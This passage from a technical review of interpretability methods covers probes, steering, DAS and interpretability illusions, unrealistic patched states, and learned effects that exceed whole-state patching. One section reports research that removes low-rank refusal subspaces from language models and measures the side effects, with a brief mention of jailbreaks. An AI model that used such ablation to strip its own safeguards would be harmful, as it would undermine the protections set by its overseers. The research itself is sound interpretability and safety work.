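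*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies three interventions to the same concept, whether an answer is correct, and explains why the interventions support different claims. In 11 language models, probes separated correct from incorrect answers best when they used two to eight dimensions.

The first intervention was steering, which adds a multiple of a direction to the state. Qwen2-7B's error rate was 61% at one extreme of steering along the probe's direction and 52% at the other. Steering along a random direction changed the rate by only 0.8 percentage points. This is evidence that the probe's direction affects the model's answers, but we can't tell from steering along one direction how many others also affect them.

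Concept erasure reduced probes to chance accuracy in five models. This doesn't determine the rank either, because in theory removing one direction is enough to stop every linear probe from detecting a yes/no concept, as removing the diagonal did in the two-copy example. Cho and colleagues also describe the erased subspace as necessary, but they measured whether a probe could still detect correctness, not whether the model still answered well, so their result shows only that the subspace is necessary for the probes.

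DAS is the only one of the three methods that limits the rank. The researcher sets the number of dimensions and measures how well the swap works at each size. Cho and colleagues tried this in five models, and the swaps worked best with one to five dimensions. They conclude that at most five dimensions carry the effect in these models at the layers they tested.

Those dimensions may not be the same for every kind of question. A probe trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on another dataset, HaluEval, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe trained on HaluEval scored 0.99. The two probes' directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.08. Each dataset has a small subspace that separates correct from incorrect answers, but a researcher who studied only one dataset could mistake its subspace for a general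 representation of correctness.

### Testing whether a subspace serves one task

A subspace can matter for one task and still serve others. One way to check is to remove it and test the network on other tasks. If performance drops on only one task, the result is ambiguous, because that task might just be easier to disrupt. Neuropsychologists address this problem by looking for a double dissociation, in which one injury impairs the first ability and spares the second, and another injury does the reverse.

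Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, found a double dissociation in small transformers trained from scratch. The networks predicted sequences such as the rolls of a biased die. Rolls of three dice (the familiar tasks) made up 90% of the training data, and rolls of many other dice made up the rest. On a new sequence, a network could recognise one of the familiar dice or estimate the probabilities of an unfamiliar one from the rolls so far.

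For each familiar task, Yan and colleagues computed a task vector, the average state on that task minus the average over all tasks. They removed the subspace spanned by these vectors and measured the effect on familiar and new tasks. They then used optimisation to find a second small subspace, perpendicular to the first, that mattered for less familiar tasks. The table gives the damage as a percentage of the improvement the network normally gains from context. At 100%, the network loses all of this improvement, and above 100% it does worse than it would without context.

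| Type of sequence | Task vectors removed: familiar tasks | Task vectors removed: new tasks | Second subspace removed: familiar tasks | Second subspace removed: new tasks | Random subspace removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice rolls | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% | 3% |
| Linear regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% | 2% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% | 3% |

A difference in fragility between the two kinds of task can't explain this pattern, because each kind survived an intervention that badly damaged the other. The second subspace's rank doesn't explain the damage either, because the random subspaces had the same rank. However, Yan and colleagues tested the second subspace more harshly than ordinary ablation would, by subtracting more than the whole projection. The separation also disappeared in the last layers, where both kinds of task contribute to the same prediction. Yan and colleagues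 found a similar arrangement of familiar and unfamiliar tasks in 12 pretrained language models, but they did not test it by intervention.

### Side effects of removing a refusal subspace

Specificity matters when developers want to change one behaviour of a model and leave the rest alone. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, tested this on refusal. They divided the requests that a model should refuse into five categories: harmful acts, copyright violations, sexual content, deception and other breaches of policy. For each category, they found a two-dimensional subspace by using PCA on the differences between the model's states under instructions to comply and under instructions to refuse.

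They then removed one category's subspace and measured the difference in log-probability between "REFUSE" and "COMPLY" on every category. In Llama-3-8B, removing a category's own subspace shifted this difference by 4.06 on average. Removing another category's subspace shifted it by 3.71, or 91% as much. This ratio was 94% in Gemma-2-9B and 96% in Mistral-7B. Random two-dimensional subspaces had effects 147 to 319 times smaller than the learned ones. A comparison with random subspaces alone would therefore have made the learned subspaces look highly specific to their categories, although they barely distinguished one category from another.

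Sharma and colleagues found broadly similar patterns for jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and in models of up to 70 billion parameters. The effects were often one-sided. In Gemma-2-9B, for example, removing the subspace for deception strongly affected requests for sexual content and harmful acts, but removing the subspaces for those two categories had little effect on deception.

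Overlap between two subspaces only weakly predicted these side effects. The correlation was about 0.35 in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.21 in Gemma-3-27B, and Mistral-Small-24B showed a different trend. Side effects were strong mainly when two subspaces overlapped and the one Sharma and colleagues removed was also closely aligned with the directions that separate refusing from complying.

Much of this effect may arise because all five categories lead to the same choice between "REFUSE" and "COMPLY". Sharma and colleagues removed the directions for that choice before measuring overlap but left them in for the interventions, so each subspace may have included part of the shared decision, much as Qwen's late logic subspace carried the digits 1 and 2. If so, the results show that developers can't safely treat these subspaces as separate controls, but they don't show that the model represents deception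 and copyright in the same way. Repeating the interventions without the shared decision directions would help to show whether the effect comes from the shared decision or from similar representations of the categories.

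## Can a swap change the answer by a route the network does not normally use?

Distributed alignment search (DAS) selects a direction if swapping it changes the network's answer in the predicted way. Makelov and colleagues showed that a direction can pass this test even when the network doesn't use it for the task, because the swap opens a route to the output that the network doesn't normally use. They called this an interpretability illusion. Several of the researchers who developed DAS dispute that label, and part of the disagreement is about what a successful swap is evidence for.

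### A network with three neurons

Makelov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a very small network. It takes a number x, multiplies it by the input weights (1, 0, 1) to get the state h = (x, 0, x), and then applies the output weights (0, 2, 1):

y = 0·h_1 + 2·h_2 + 1·h_3 = x

The third neuron copies the input, and the network computes its output from that copy. The first neuron also copies the input, but its output weight is 0. The second has the largest output weight, but its value is 0 on every input.

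They call a direction causally disconnected if no change along it affects the output, as with the first neuron. A direction is dormant if swapping its values between ordinary inputs has almost no effect, but some other value would change the output, as with the second neuron.

Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). A patch that transfers x should make the network output 5.

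| Direction | State after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron, (1, 0, 0) | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second neuron, (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third neuron, (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Mix of the first two, (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching either of the first two neurons alone has no effect, but patching along a direction that mixes them produces the full change in output. The difference between the two states is (4, 0, 4), and its projection onto the mixed direction is (2, 2, 0). The first neuron differs between the inputs, and the patch moves half of that difference into the second neuron, whose output weight doubles it. The third neuron keeps its base value of 1. A researcher who looked only at the output couldn't tell this patch from the one on the third neuron.

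The patch has the strongest effect when its direction mixes the disconnected and dormant neurons equally. If the direction lies at an angle α from the disconnected neuron towards the dormant one, the patch changes the dormant neuron by cos α sin α times the difference between the inputs. This factor is largest at 45 degrees, where it is one half.

### A misleading direction in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues returned to the apple task to look for the same effect in a language model. Wang and colleagues had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0) pass on whether the repeated name comes first or second in the opening clause, and that the name movers in later layers use this information. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups of heads but contributes little to the task, so it is a good place to check whether DAS can find a variable where there probably isn't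 one.

They used DAS to find one direction in this MLP's hidden activations and another in the residual stream just after the layer, both at the last token. The base and source sentences had the same giver, John, and differed only in the order of the opening names. A patch that transfers the position of the repeated name should therefore change the answer from "Mary" to "John". They measured the percentage by which the patch reduced the logit difference between the right and the wrong name. At 100%, the two names have equal logits on average.

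The MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons, and an output matrix W_out turns their values into the 768 numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream. At least 2,304 independent directions among the hidden neurons therefore have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues split the learned direction into the part that lies within these disconnected directions and the remainder, then patched along each separately.

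| What the patch replaces | MLP: reduction in logit difference | MLP: answers changed | Residual stream: reduction in logit difference | Residual stream: answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole state | −8% | 0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Disconnected part alone | 0% | 0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |

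Patching the whole MLP made the network slightly more confident in the right name, while patching only the learned direction removed almost half of that name's lead. Most of this reduction depended on the direction's disconnected part, as in the three-neuron network. The MLP's output normally differed little between the two name orders, but patching the direction made it differ strongly.

The direction in the residual stream worked almost as well without its disconnected part. This check is less strict than the one for the MLP, because every direction in the residual stream can affect some later component. Makelov and colleagues instead counted a direction as disconnected if it does not affect where three name movers attend. As further evidence, the learned direction had a cosine of 0.78 with the direction that most affects the name movers' attention, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.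 The heads that pass on the name's position were also the only components whose output along the learned direction depended on the order of the names.

They recommend patching in the residual stream because every update at a token position goes through it, so no earlier component can bypass the patch. Effect size is a less reliable guide, because Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that patching the direction Makelov and colleagues consider faithful also had a larger effect than patching the whole state.

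Overfitting can't easily explain the result for the MLP, because the test sentences used names, objects, places and a template that were not in the training data. The problem also remained when the researchers allowed more dimensions. A 100-dimensional subspace of the MLP reduced the logit difference by 62%, but by only 17% when they separated the disconnected parts of its directions from the rest. The corresponding reductions for the residual stream were 190% and 200%.

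### Why the MLP's own computation may not matter

Makelov and colleagues then repeated the search on an MLP with random weights. They kept the real MLP in place so that the network still worked, and added only the change that the patch caused in the random MLP's output. DAS found a direction with a larger effect than before. The random MLP had learned nothing about names, so the effect seems to depend on where the layer is rather than on what it computes.

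They expect such directions in almost any MLP that lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The MLP receives the information in its input, and its hidden neurons usually preserve enough of it to distinguish the two cases. Its output matrix can write in any direction of the residual stream, including the one that the later component reads. A search can find a direction that uses both properties, even if the MLP normally does nothing with the information.

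Another possible explanation is that the MLP contains two signals about the name's position that normally cancel out. The three-neuron network also fits this description. Its state always has equal components along (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (1, −1, 0)/√2, which contribute x and −x to the output. The network computes x − x + x, and a patch along one of these directions breaks the cancellation. Makelov and colleagues can't rule this out for the MLP in GPT-2, but they think strong signals that cancel almost exactly are unlikely to be common. The result with random weights also counts against this explanation, since the cancelling signals would have to be present in layers that had never learned the task.

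They also acknowledge that the three-neuron network doesn't itself determine which direction is the real one. Suppose we describe its state using three new perpendicular axes:

d_1 = (1, 1, 0)/√2, d_2 = (−1, 1, −2)/√6 and d_3 = (−1, 1, 1)/√3

In these coordinates the state is (0.71x, −1.22x, 0) and the output weights are (1.41, 0, 1.73). The supposedly misleading direction d_1 now carries the input to the output, while d_2 is disconnected and d_3 is dormant. The original third neuron is now a mix of d_2 and d_3, so it has exchanged roles with d_1.

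Makelov and colleagues reply that a similar change of axes in GPT-2 would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream. They consider components such as MLPs and attention heads meaningful units because they seem to do different kinds of work. This is a reasonable assumption about what makes a good explanation, but the swap doesn't test it.

### What successful fact editing shows

The same problem affects claims about where a network stores facts. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction for each of 40 pairs of facts in GPT-2 XL, for example to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Patches along these directions often worked, but the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of each direction, and patching the whole MLP had almost no effect.

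Each of these patches has an equivalent permanent edit to the network's weights. Meng and colleagues had developed an editing method called ROME, which changes a fact by adding a matrix of rank one, abᵀ, to an MLP's output matrix. For an MLP state h, the edit adds (b·h)a to the layer's output. A patch along v from the source state h_s into the base state h_b instead adds

((h_s − h_b)·v) W_out v

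If we set a to this vector and scale b so that b·h_b = 1, the edit and the patch change the output at that token in exactly the same way. The edit also acts on every other token, but Makelov and colleagues found that this made a negligible difference to the results.

They also did the reverse, starting from ROME edits and looking for interventions on a single direction with the same effect. They found close matches in layers 20 to 35. When they removed the disconnected part, the interventions almost completely stopped working, scoring below 0.001 on a scale where 1 means the model is certain of the new answer.

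This may explain how ROME can change a fact by editing a layer that doesn't seem to store it, as Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) found. An editing method is meant to change the network, so opening a new route isn't a fault. But if an edit can work that way, its success is poor evidence that the edited layer held the fact.

### The case against calling it an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test for an illusion also rejects explanations that everyone accepts. In the three-neuron network, both sides treat the third neuron as a sound explanation. But the output ignores the direction (0, −1, 2) as well as the first neuron, because 2 × (−1) + 2 = 0. The third neuron's direction therefore has a disconnected part:

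(0, 0, 1) = (0, −0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2)

If the researcher removes the disconnected part and patches with the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), the output rises from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. The patch keeps 20% of its effect, so the third neuron would count as an illusion.

The 20% depends on whether the remainder, which is shorter than length one, is rescaled to length one. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales it, which they say would make the apparent illusion even larger. In fact, the rescaled patch gives the state (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so the third neuron passes. The misleading direction passes too, because removing its disconnected part leaves the same direction, (0, 2, 1). Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, compared with 20% for the third neuron. The test therefore can't identify the misleading direction in this network with or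 without rescaling, which supports the broader objection. The test is more informative for GPT-2's MLP, where the output depends on 768 dimensions instead of one.

Wu and colleagues also argue that a disconnected part is no reason for suspicion. A network's states vary in particular directions, and those directions can include components that later layers ignore. In the three-neuron network, all the states lie along (1, 0, 1), which includes the disconnected first neuron. Wu and colleagues agree that the effect will be common in MLPs, but regard it as a fact about the geometry of the network's states. On this view, "copy x" and "x − x + x" are both valid descriptions of the small network, and causal abstraction does not guarantee that only one algorithm will fit.

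Wu and colleagues also criticise the experiments. The MLP test changed 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find a variable. GPT-2 small solves about 92% of these sentences, and swaps in their earlier work on Alpaca were about 85% accurate even in demanding tests. A researcher who used interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) would therefore have rejected the MLP direction. They also warn that the logit measure can make a trivial change look large. A patch that lowered the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would halve the logit difference without changing the answer.

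GPT-2 small behaved differently from that example. Its average logit difference was about 3.3, so a 46.7% reduction lowers the odds in favour of the right name from roughly 27:1 to 6:1. Makelov and colleagues also point out that several heads normally jointly pass on the name's position, so one component might matter a good deal even if it can't change the answer alone. The MLP direction does affect the output, but it would mislead only someone who took a partial shift as evidence of a variable.

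The criticism of the fact experiment is harder to answer. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. A direction could succeed by simply producing the source's answer, and many directions might do that for one pair without working for any other. Wu and colleagues would require training on many examples and testing on new ones. The apple-task experiment did this, so the objection doesn't apply to it.

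Wu and colleagues got much the same results from their own search on the apple task. A single direction had an IIA of 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. They also traced the information to the layer's attention heads, whose combined output had an IIA of 48%. Each head alone had an IIA of 0%, so a search restricted to single heads would have missed the variable.

Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS, co-authored both this reply and the version of the original criticism published at ICLR 2024. That version still uses the word "illusion", but adds that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. It still advises patching in the residual stream and checking a subspace by more than its effect on the output.

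Huang and Hahn followed this advice by patching subspaces of the residual stream. Their method also looks for subspaces that vary independently, rather than those with the largest effect. This should make it less likely to choose a direction like (1, 1, 0)/√2 in the three-neuron network, because the state's components along that direction and along (1, −1, 0)/√2 are always equal. Changing only one of them creates a combination that never occurs naturally.

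### States that the network never produces

No input to the three-neuron network can produce the patched state (3, 2, 1). In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Satchel Grant and colleagues examined how often interventions produce such states and when this undermines the conclusions drawn from the interventions.

Swapping coordinates will provably produce unnatural states in most cases if a researcher tries enough swaps. Suppose a network's natural states fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre, so it lies outside the circle. The only convex shapes that contain the result of every possible swap are boxes whose sides are parallel to the coordinate axes.

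Grant and colleagues then measured the effect in language models for three interventions: adding the average difference between two groups of states, replacing a state with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, and swapping subspaces with Boundless DAS. They compared the altered states with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, which measures how far one cloud of points has to move to match another. For all three interventions, the altered states were farther from natural states than natural states were from each other.

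An unnatural state can be harmless. Patching the third neuron in the small network gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces, but this makes no difference because the output doesn't depend on the first neuron. A swap can also be harmless when later layers use only the sign of a variable and its exact size varies with a second variable. The swap may then combine two values that never occur together, without changing how the network responds.

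Whether a mismatch is harmless also depends on the claim being made. If two changes cancel before the output, a claim about the network's answer still holds, but a claim about the steps in between could be wrong.

Grant and colleagues give an example in which an unnatural state does mislead. A network has a state of four numbers, from which three units compute

u_1 = max(0, 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 − 0.5)

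u_2 = max(0, h_2 − 0.5)

u_3 = max(0, h_1 + h_2 − h_3 − h_4)

The network answers A if any unit is positive and B otherwise. The natural states for A are (1, 0, 1, 0), which activates u_1, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which activates u_2. The natural states for B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which activate no units. The third unit is inactive on all four states.

A researcher might try to turn B into A by adding the difference between the average A state and the average B state, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). After this patch the network answers A, but only because u_3, a unit it never uses for these inputs, is now 0.5, while u_1 and u_2 are still 0.

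If the researcher moves the altered state to the nearest point between the two natural A states, all three units return to 0 and the answer is B again. Grant and colleagues take this to confirm that the unnatural state caused the effect. The evidence isn't quite conclusive, because the new point, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), is an average of natural states and never occurs naturally either.

An intervention can also have side effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third answer, C, which becomes more likely as a signal from the context increases. After the patch, a signal of 0.8 is enough to make the network answer C, whereas from any of the four natural states the signal would have to exceed 1.25. An experimenter who tested the patch only with weaker signals would see the expected answer every time. Nobody can test every context, so Grant and colleagues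 recommend testing several and reporting how far the altered states are from natural ones.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) measures how much its interventions changed the internal states of Google's Gemma 3. After steering, patching or adding noise, the altered states had a cosine similarity of more than 0.99 with the originals, and their lengths changed by at most 10%. However, the middle 90% of cosine similarities between pairs of natural states fell between 0.997 and 1.000, so a value just above 0.99 could still be unusually low. It is more persuasive that the interventions disturbed the states by similar amounts at different token positions but affected the model's confidence at only one of them, because general damage to the network would not explain that difference.

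### Training the swap to produce realistic states

Researchers can also include realism in the search itself. Grant and colleagues do this with a counterfactual latent loss. For each swap, the high-level model specifies which values the variables should have afterwards. The researcher collects natural states from inputs that have those values and averages them to get a target, h\*. If ĥ is the state after the swap, the extra loss is

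½‖ĥ − h\*‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h\*)

where the first term measures the distance to the target and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. Training adds this loss, multiplied by a chosen weight, to the usual DAS loss.

In the three-neuron network, the target for a swap from 5 into 1 would be (5, 0, 5). A patch along (1, 0, 1)/√2 reaches this target exactly and gives the right output, while patches along the third neuron and the misleading mix miss it. The loss would therefore favour a direction with a large disconnected part. This fits Wu and colleagues' argument that such a part isn't a fault in itself. It also means that avoiding disconnected directions and keeping states realistic are different goals.

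Grant and colleagues tested the loss on the price task from the Boundless DAS study of Alpaca. With a small weight on the loss, the altered states moved closer to natural ones and the swaps stayed as accurate. They had to generate extra inputs because the original dataset contained few examples with exactly the right values.

They also tried a version that applies the loss only within the subspaces for the variables. In a small artificial task with ten classes, the earth mover's distance was 0.007 after training with this loss alone and 0.032 after training on the network's answers. Accuracy was almost perfect with both (99.9% and 99.7%). The more useful result is that the new loss did better when they trained the subspace on one group of classes and tested it on another.

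Across 30 training runs, distance from natural states accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on the new classes. This suggests that unrealistic swaps generalise less well, but the runs used different losses, which may also have affected accuracy in other ways. Grant and colleagues also caution that the method reduces both harmless and harmful mismatches, and that a state close to the natural ones can still activate a hidden route.

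## Why can a learned part of the state have a larger effect than the whole?

Copying a single learned direction of the state at a site can have a larger effect than copying the whole state, even though the whole state includes everything the network has computed there. Makelov and colleagues found this with a direction they learned in GPT-2's residual stream. Such results are common, and the extra effect could come from the network or from the method.

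### The puzzle in CausalGym

In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) compared seven ways of finding a direction on 29 tasks of English grammar. In one task, the base "The author near the senators" should continue with "is", and the source "The authors near the senators" with "are". They patched one direction at a time and scored each patch by how far it moved the log odds from the base's answer towards the source's. For each method, they took the score at the best position in each layer and averaged these scores over the layers. The table gives some of the averages for Pythia-1b.

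| What the patch replaces | Score | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Direction from DAS | 10.74 | 3.34 |
| Whole state | 4.23 | 4.29 |
| Direction from a probe | 3.66 | 4.24 |
| Difference between class averages | 3.17 | 3.09 |
| Direction from PCA | 2.07 | 1.78 |
| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.04 |

A score of 4.23 means the odds of the source's answer rose by a factor of about 69, and a score of 10.74 means they rose by a factor of about 46,000. At each of the nine model sizes in the benchmark, DAS scored a median of 2.1 to 3.1 times as high as whole-state patching.

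Arora and colleagues suspected that DAS owed much of its lead to training on the model's outputs. They repeated the tasks with "dog" and "give" as the answers, and defined selectivity as the score on the real task minus the score on this control. DAS could also learn to produce these arbitrary words, and in Pythia-1b subtracting the control score removed its whole lead, leaving it less selective than whole-state patching or a probe. Whole-state patching kept its score because swapping the sentences barely changes the odds between "dog" and "give". DAS also found effects in a newly initialised model.

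A control task measures how flexible a method is, but not how much of its effect at a particular site comes from the network. To assess that, Tanyel and Ayvaz compare the learned effect with the effect of patching the whole state at the same site, because whole-state patching involves no learning. They call the learned effect inflated if it is larger than the whole-state effect.

### How the effects of the parts add up

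Let z again be the logit of the source's answer minus the logit of the base's answer. Write Δ = h_s − h_b for the difference between the two states at a site, and w for the gradient of z there, taken halfway between the two states. If Δ is small enough for curvature not to matter, whole-state patching changes z by

wᵀΔ

A patch along a direction d of length one moves the state by (dᵀΔ)d, so it changes z by

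(wᵀd)(dᵀΔ) = dᵀ(wΔᵀ)d

Averaging over many pairs of inputs gives the effect of d as

e(d) = dᵀMd, where M = ½(E[wΔᵀ] + E[Δwᵀ])

Here E is the average over pairs, and M is the symmetric part of E[wΔᵀ]. Using M instead of E[wΔᵀ] leaves every e(d) unchanged. The largest eigenvalue of M is the largest effect that any single direction can have.

For any complete set of perpendicular directions, the effects e(d) add up to the trace of M (the sum of its diagonal entries), which equals the average of wᵀΔ, the effect of the whole state. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts together move the answer in the opposite direction.

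Tanyel and Ayvaz give an example with two coordinates. The inputs differ only in the first coordinate, so Δ = (1, 0). The output responds equally to both coordinates, so w = (1, 1). Then M has the rows (1, ½) and (½, 0), and its eigenvalues are 1.207 and −0.207.

| What the patch replaces | Change in the state | Effect on z |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Direction of Δ | (1, 0) | 1 |
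| Direction of w | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| Direction halfway between Δ and w | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| Direction perpendicular to the halfway one | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

The halfway direction has the largest effect because it moves the second coordinate, which is the same in both inputs. It gains 0.354 there and loses only 0.146 on the first coordinate. The perpendicular direction has a negative effect because it moves the second coordinate in the opposite direction. The direction of Δ isolates the difference between the inputs perfectly but has a smaller effect than the halfway direction, so a larger effect doesn't mean that a method has isolated the variable more cleanly.

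If w is (0, 1) instead, the whole state has no effect, but the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5. This is the dormant pathway that Makelov and colleagues described. Their illusion and the inflated scores in CausalGym can therefore arise from the same geometry, at different angles between w and Δ. When every pair has the same direction of w, and θ is the angle between w and the average change, the largest possible effect is

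½(1 + 1/cos θ)

times the effect of the whole state. This is 1.207 at 45 degrees and 3.38 at 80 degrees.

### Why the usual loss selects such a direction

DAS normally minimises −log p, where p is the probability of the wanted answer. This loss reaches zero only when p is 1. The source run usually gives some probability to other words, so a patch that reproduced it exactly would still have a loss above zero. Training can reduce the loss below that level by turning the direction towards the one with the largest effect.

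A squared error, (e(d) − T)², is smallest when the patch has the total effect T, the effect of replacing the entire input. It penalises overshooting T as much as undershooting it. Other methods, such as that of Huang and Hahn, don't use the effect on the output, so nothing in them should particularly favour the halfway direction. A difference between class averages follows the change in the state. If all pairs change the state along one line, patching along this difference has the same effect, to first order, as patching the whole state.

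### The same searches with a different target

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this explanation on 90 tasks and fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They began with the last layer's output at the final position, where whole-state patching has an effect of exactly T. They left out combinations of task and model with too little data or no clear total effect. In 1,124 of the remaining 1,168 combinations, at least one direction had an effect clearly above T.

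The effect of DAS with its usual loss exceeded T in 1,096 of the 1,124 cases. Its median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times T, depending on the model. When training started from the same random directions but used the squared error, the effect differed from T by a median of 3.0%. This is strong evidence that the usual loss causes the excess, because the network, the data and the starting points were the same.

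They also ruled out a flaw in the benchmark's pairs as the explanation. Some of CausalGym's pairs for singular and plural subjects also change the noun itself, for example from "senators" to "minister". If changing the noun pushed the answer the other way, the whole state's effect would look too small. With pairs that changed only the number, DAS still exceeded T in all 84 cases.

Testing on new examples doesn't remove the excess either, because a direction can overshoot in the same way on every example. With new sentence templates for the two-name apple task, DAS exceeded T in all 13 cases. Tests with quite different constructions often removed the excess, but mainly in cases where no direction had an effect above T any more.

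The theory worked well at this site. In tasks with two possible answers, the median angle between the average change in the state and the direction the output responds to was 79.7 degrees, so most of the change had no direct effect on the answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz used this angle alone to predict the largest possible effect before training, with a median error of 2.1% to 5.6% per model. The exception was Gemma-2-9B, which compresses large logits. In 47 of its 71 tasks, the largest effect exceeded the first-order prediction, but this no longer happened in any task when they removed the compression.

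In 28 cases, DAS failed to exceed T even though some direction could. Nearly all of them involved words such as "ever". The model already gave the base's answer, "ever", a probability of less than 1%. Lowering that probability further would have increased z but hardly reduced a loss based on the other answer's probability.

### The apple task with twenty names

With twenty names instead of two, no single direction had an effect as large as T in any model, and the median effect of DAS was 0.15 to 0.23 times T. The total effect involves many pairs of names, and the formula for the logit difference implies that each pair has its own direction in the final state.

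A single direction can't always match the whole state's effect on every pair of inputs. Suppose w and Δ are both (1, 0) for one pair and both (0, 1) for another. Patching the whole state has an effect of 1 on each pair. Patching along a direction (cos φ, sin φ) has an effect of cos²φ on the first pair and sin²φ on the second, so the average effect is ½ for every φ.

The excess returned when Tanyel and Ayvaz allowed more dimensions. At rank 16, the effects of DAS were 1.13 to 1.60 times T in every case. So when a learned subspace has a smaller effect than the whole state, this doesn't show that the objective is harmless, because the rank may be too low for the excess to appear.

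### Inside the network and through attention

Patching the whole state at an earlier site may have an effect well below T, because the other positions still hold information from the base input. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured this effect, which they call G, at 18,221 combinations of layer and position in six small models. The effect of patching with DAS exceeded G at 16,489 of them (90%). The median excess at those sites was 0.14 T, but some were much larger. For example, in Qwen2.5-0.5B on movie reviews, patching the verb "cherished" at layer 10 had an effect of 0.09 T with the whole state and 0.86 T with the learned direction.

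The whole state can also have a small effect because the information matters only in combination with another position. To allow for this, they measured how much each site added when they patched it together with one other part of the sentence. At 4,300 sites, the whole state still had no clear positive effect but the DAS direction did. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 0.04 T.

Much of the excess comes from changes in where the later layers attend. Each attention head gives every position a score, and positions with higher scores have more influence on the result. If a is the gradient of one such score, whole-state patching changes the score by about aᵀΔ, while the best direction changes it by

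½(aᵀΔ + ‖a‖‖Δ‖)

This can be positive even when aᵀΔ is zero, so patching along one direction can increase attention to a position even when patching the whole state does not.

To measure the contribution of attention, Tanyel and Ayvaz kept all later attention weights at their values from the base run. This removed 58% of the total amount by which DAS exceeded G, but only 10% of the effect of whole-state patching. For "cherished", it reduced the effect of DAS from 0.86 T to 0.09 T. It removed nothing at the last state, because no attention follows.

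Changing the target also worked here when the new target was each site's own G. A squared error with that target produced effects close to G. With T as the target, the same loss produced effects that exceeded G by a median of 0.09 T, almost as much as the usual loss did (0.11 T), because most sites don't carry the whole effect. The excess can also arise without training. Excluding the apple task, the difference between class averages had 0.88 times the total effect of whole-state patching, and the average gradient had 0.93 times. The direction halfway between them had 2.11 times that effect.

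The first-order theory is less accurate inside the network. Its predictions of the excess had an average rank correlation of 0.62 with the measured values, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. At 4,894 sites, at least one trained direction exceeded the predicted maximum. Attention accounted for 85% of the effect at those sites, and its response to a patch is too nonlinear for a gradient to describe fully.

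### CausalGym re-examined

When Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt CausalGym's results, they compared patching the whole state with patching the part DAS learned, at the positions where DAS scored best. Patching the whole state had about as large an effect there as at its own best positions. DAS's lead therefore came almost entirely from having a larger effect than the whole state at the same positions, rather than from finding better places to intervene.

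They also found a mistake in the benchmark's code that mixed up the token positions of the base and source sentences and affected 19 of the 29 tasks. After they corrected it for five model sizes, the score for the difference between class averages on those tasks rose from 0.58–0.78 of the whole state's score to 0.96–0.98, and the score for probes rose to 0.96–1.00. The mistake had made these simpler methods look worse than they were, but DAS still scored 1.9 to 3.7 times as high as the whole state.

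Whole-state patching confirmed at least one of the benchmark's findings. In "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", the word "No" makes "any" a suitable continuation, whereas "The" would call for "some". Arora and colleagues had concluded that Pythia-1b passes this information from "No" to "that", then to "has" and then to the main verb, and whole-state patching showed the same path. But at "No" in layers 6 to 8, DAS had an effect of 1.1 to 1.4 T, while whole-state patching had an effect of at most 0.06 T. A researcher who relied on DAS alone could conclude that "No" still mattered in those layers, when the network had already passed the information on.

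### A three-step check for learned effects

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for anyone who reports a learned effect:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, both alone and together with one other part of the sentence, and give its uncertainty.
2. Divide the learned effect by the larger of these. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective and don't count it as stronger evidence about the site.
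3. If the learned direction has an effect but the whole state has no clear positive one, don't conclude that the network uses the site.

They also advise repeating the learned patch with attention frozen. The check needs at most five patched runs per test pair and no gradients. The table gives the check's results for the movie review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it", with effects in multiples of T.

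| Site | Whole state | Learned direction | Learned direction, attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
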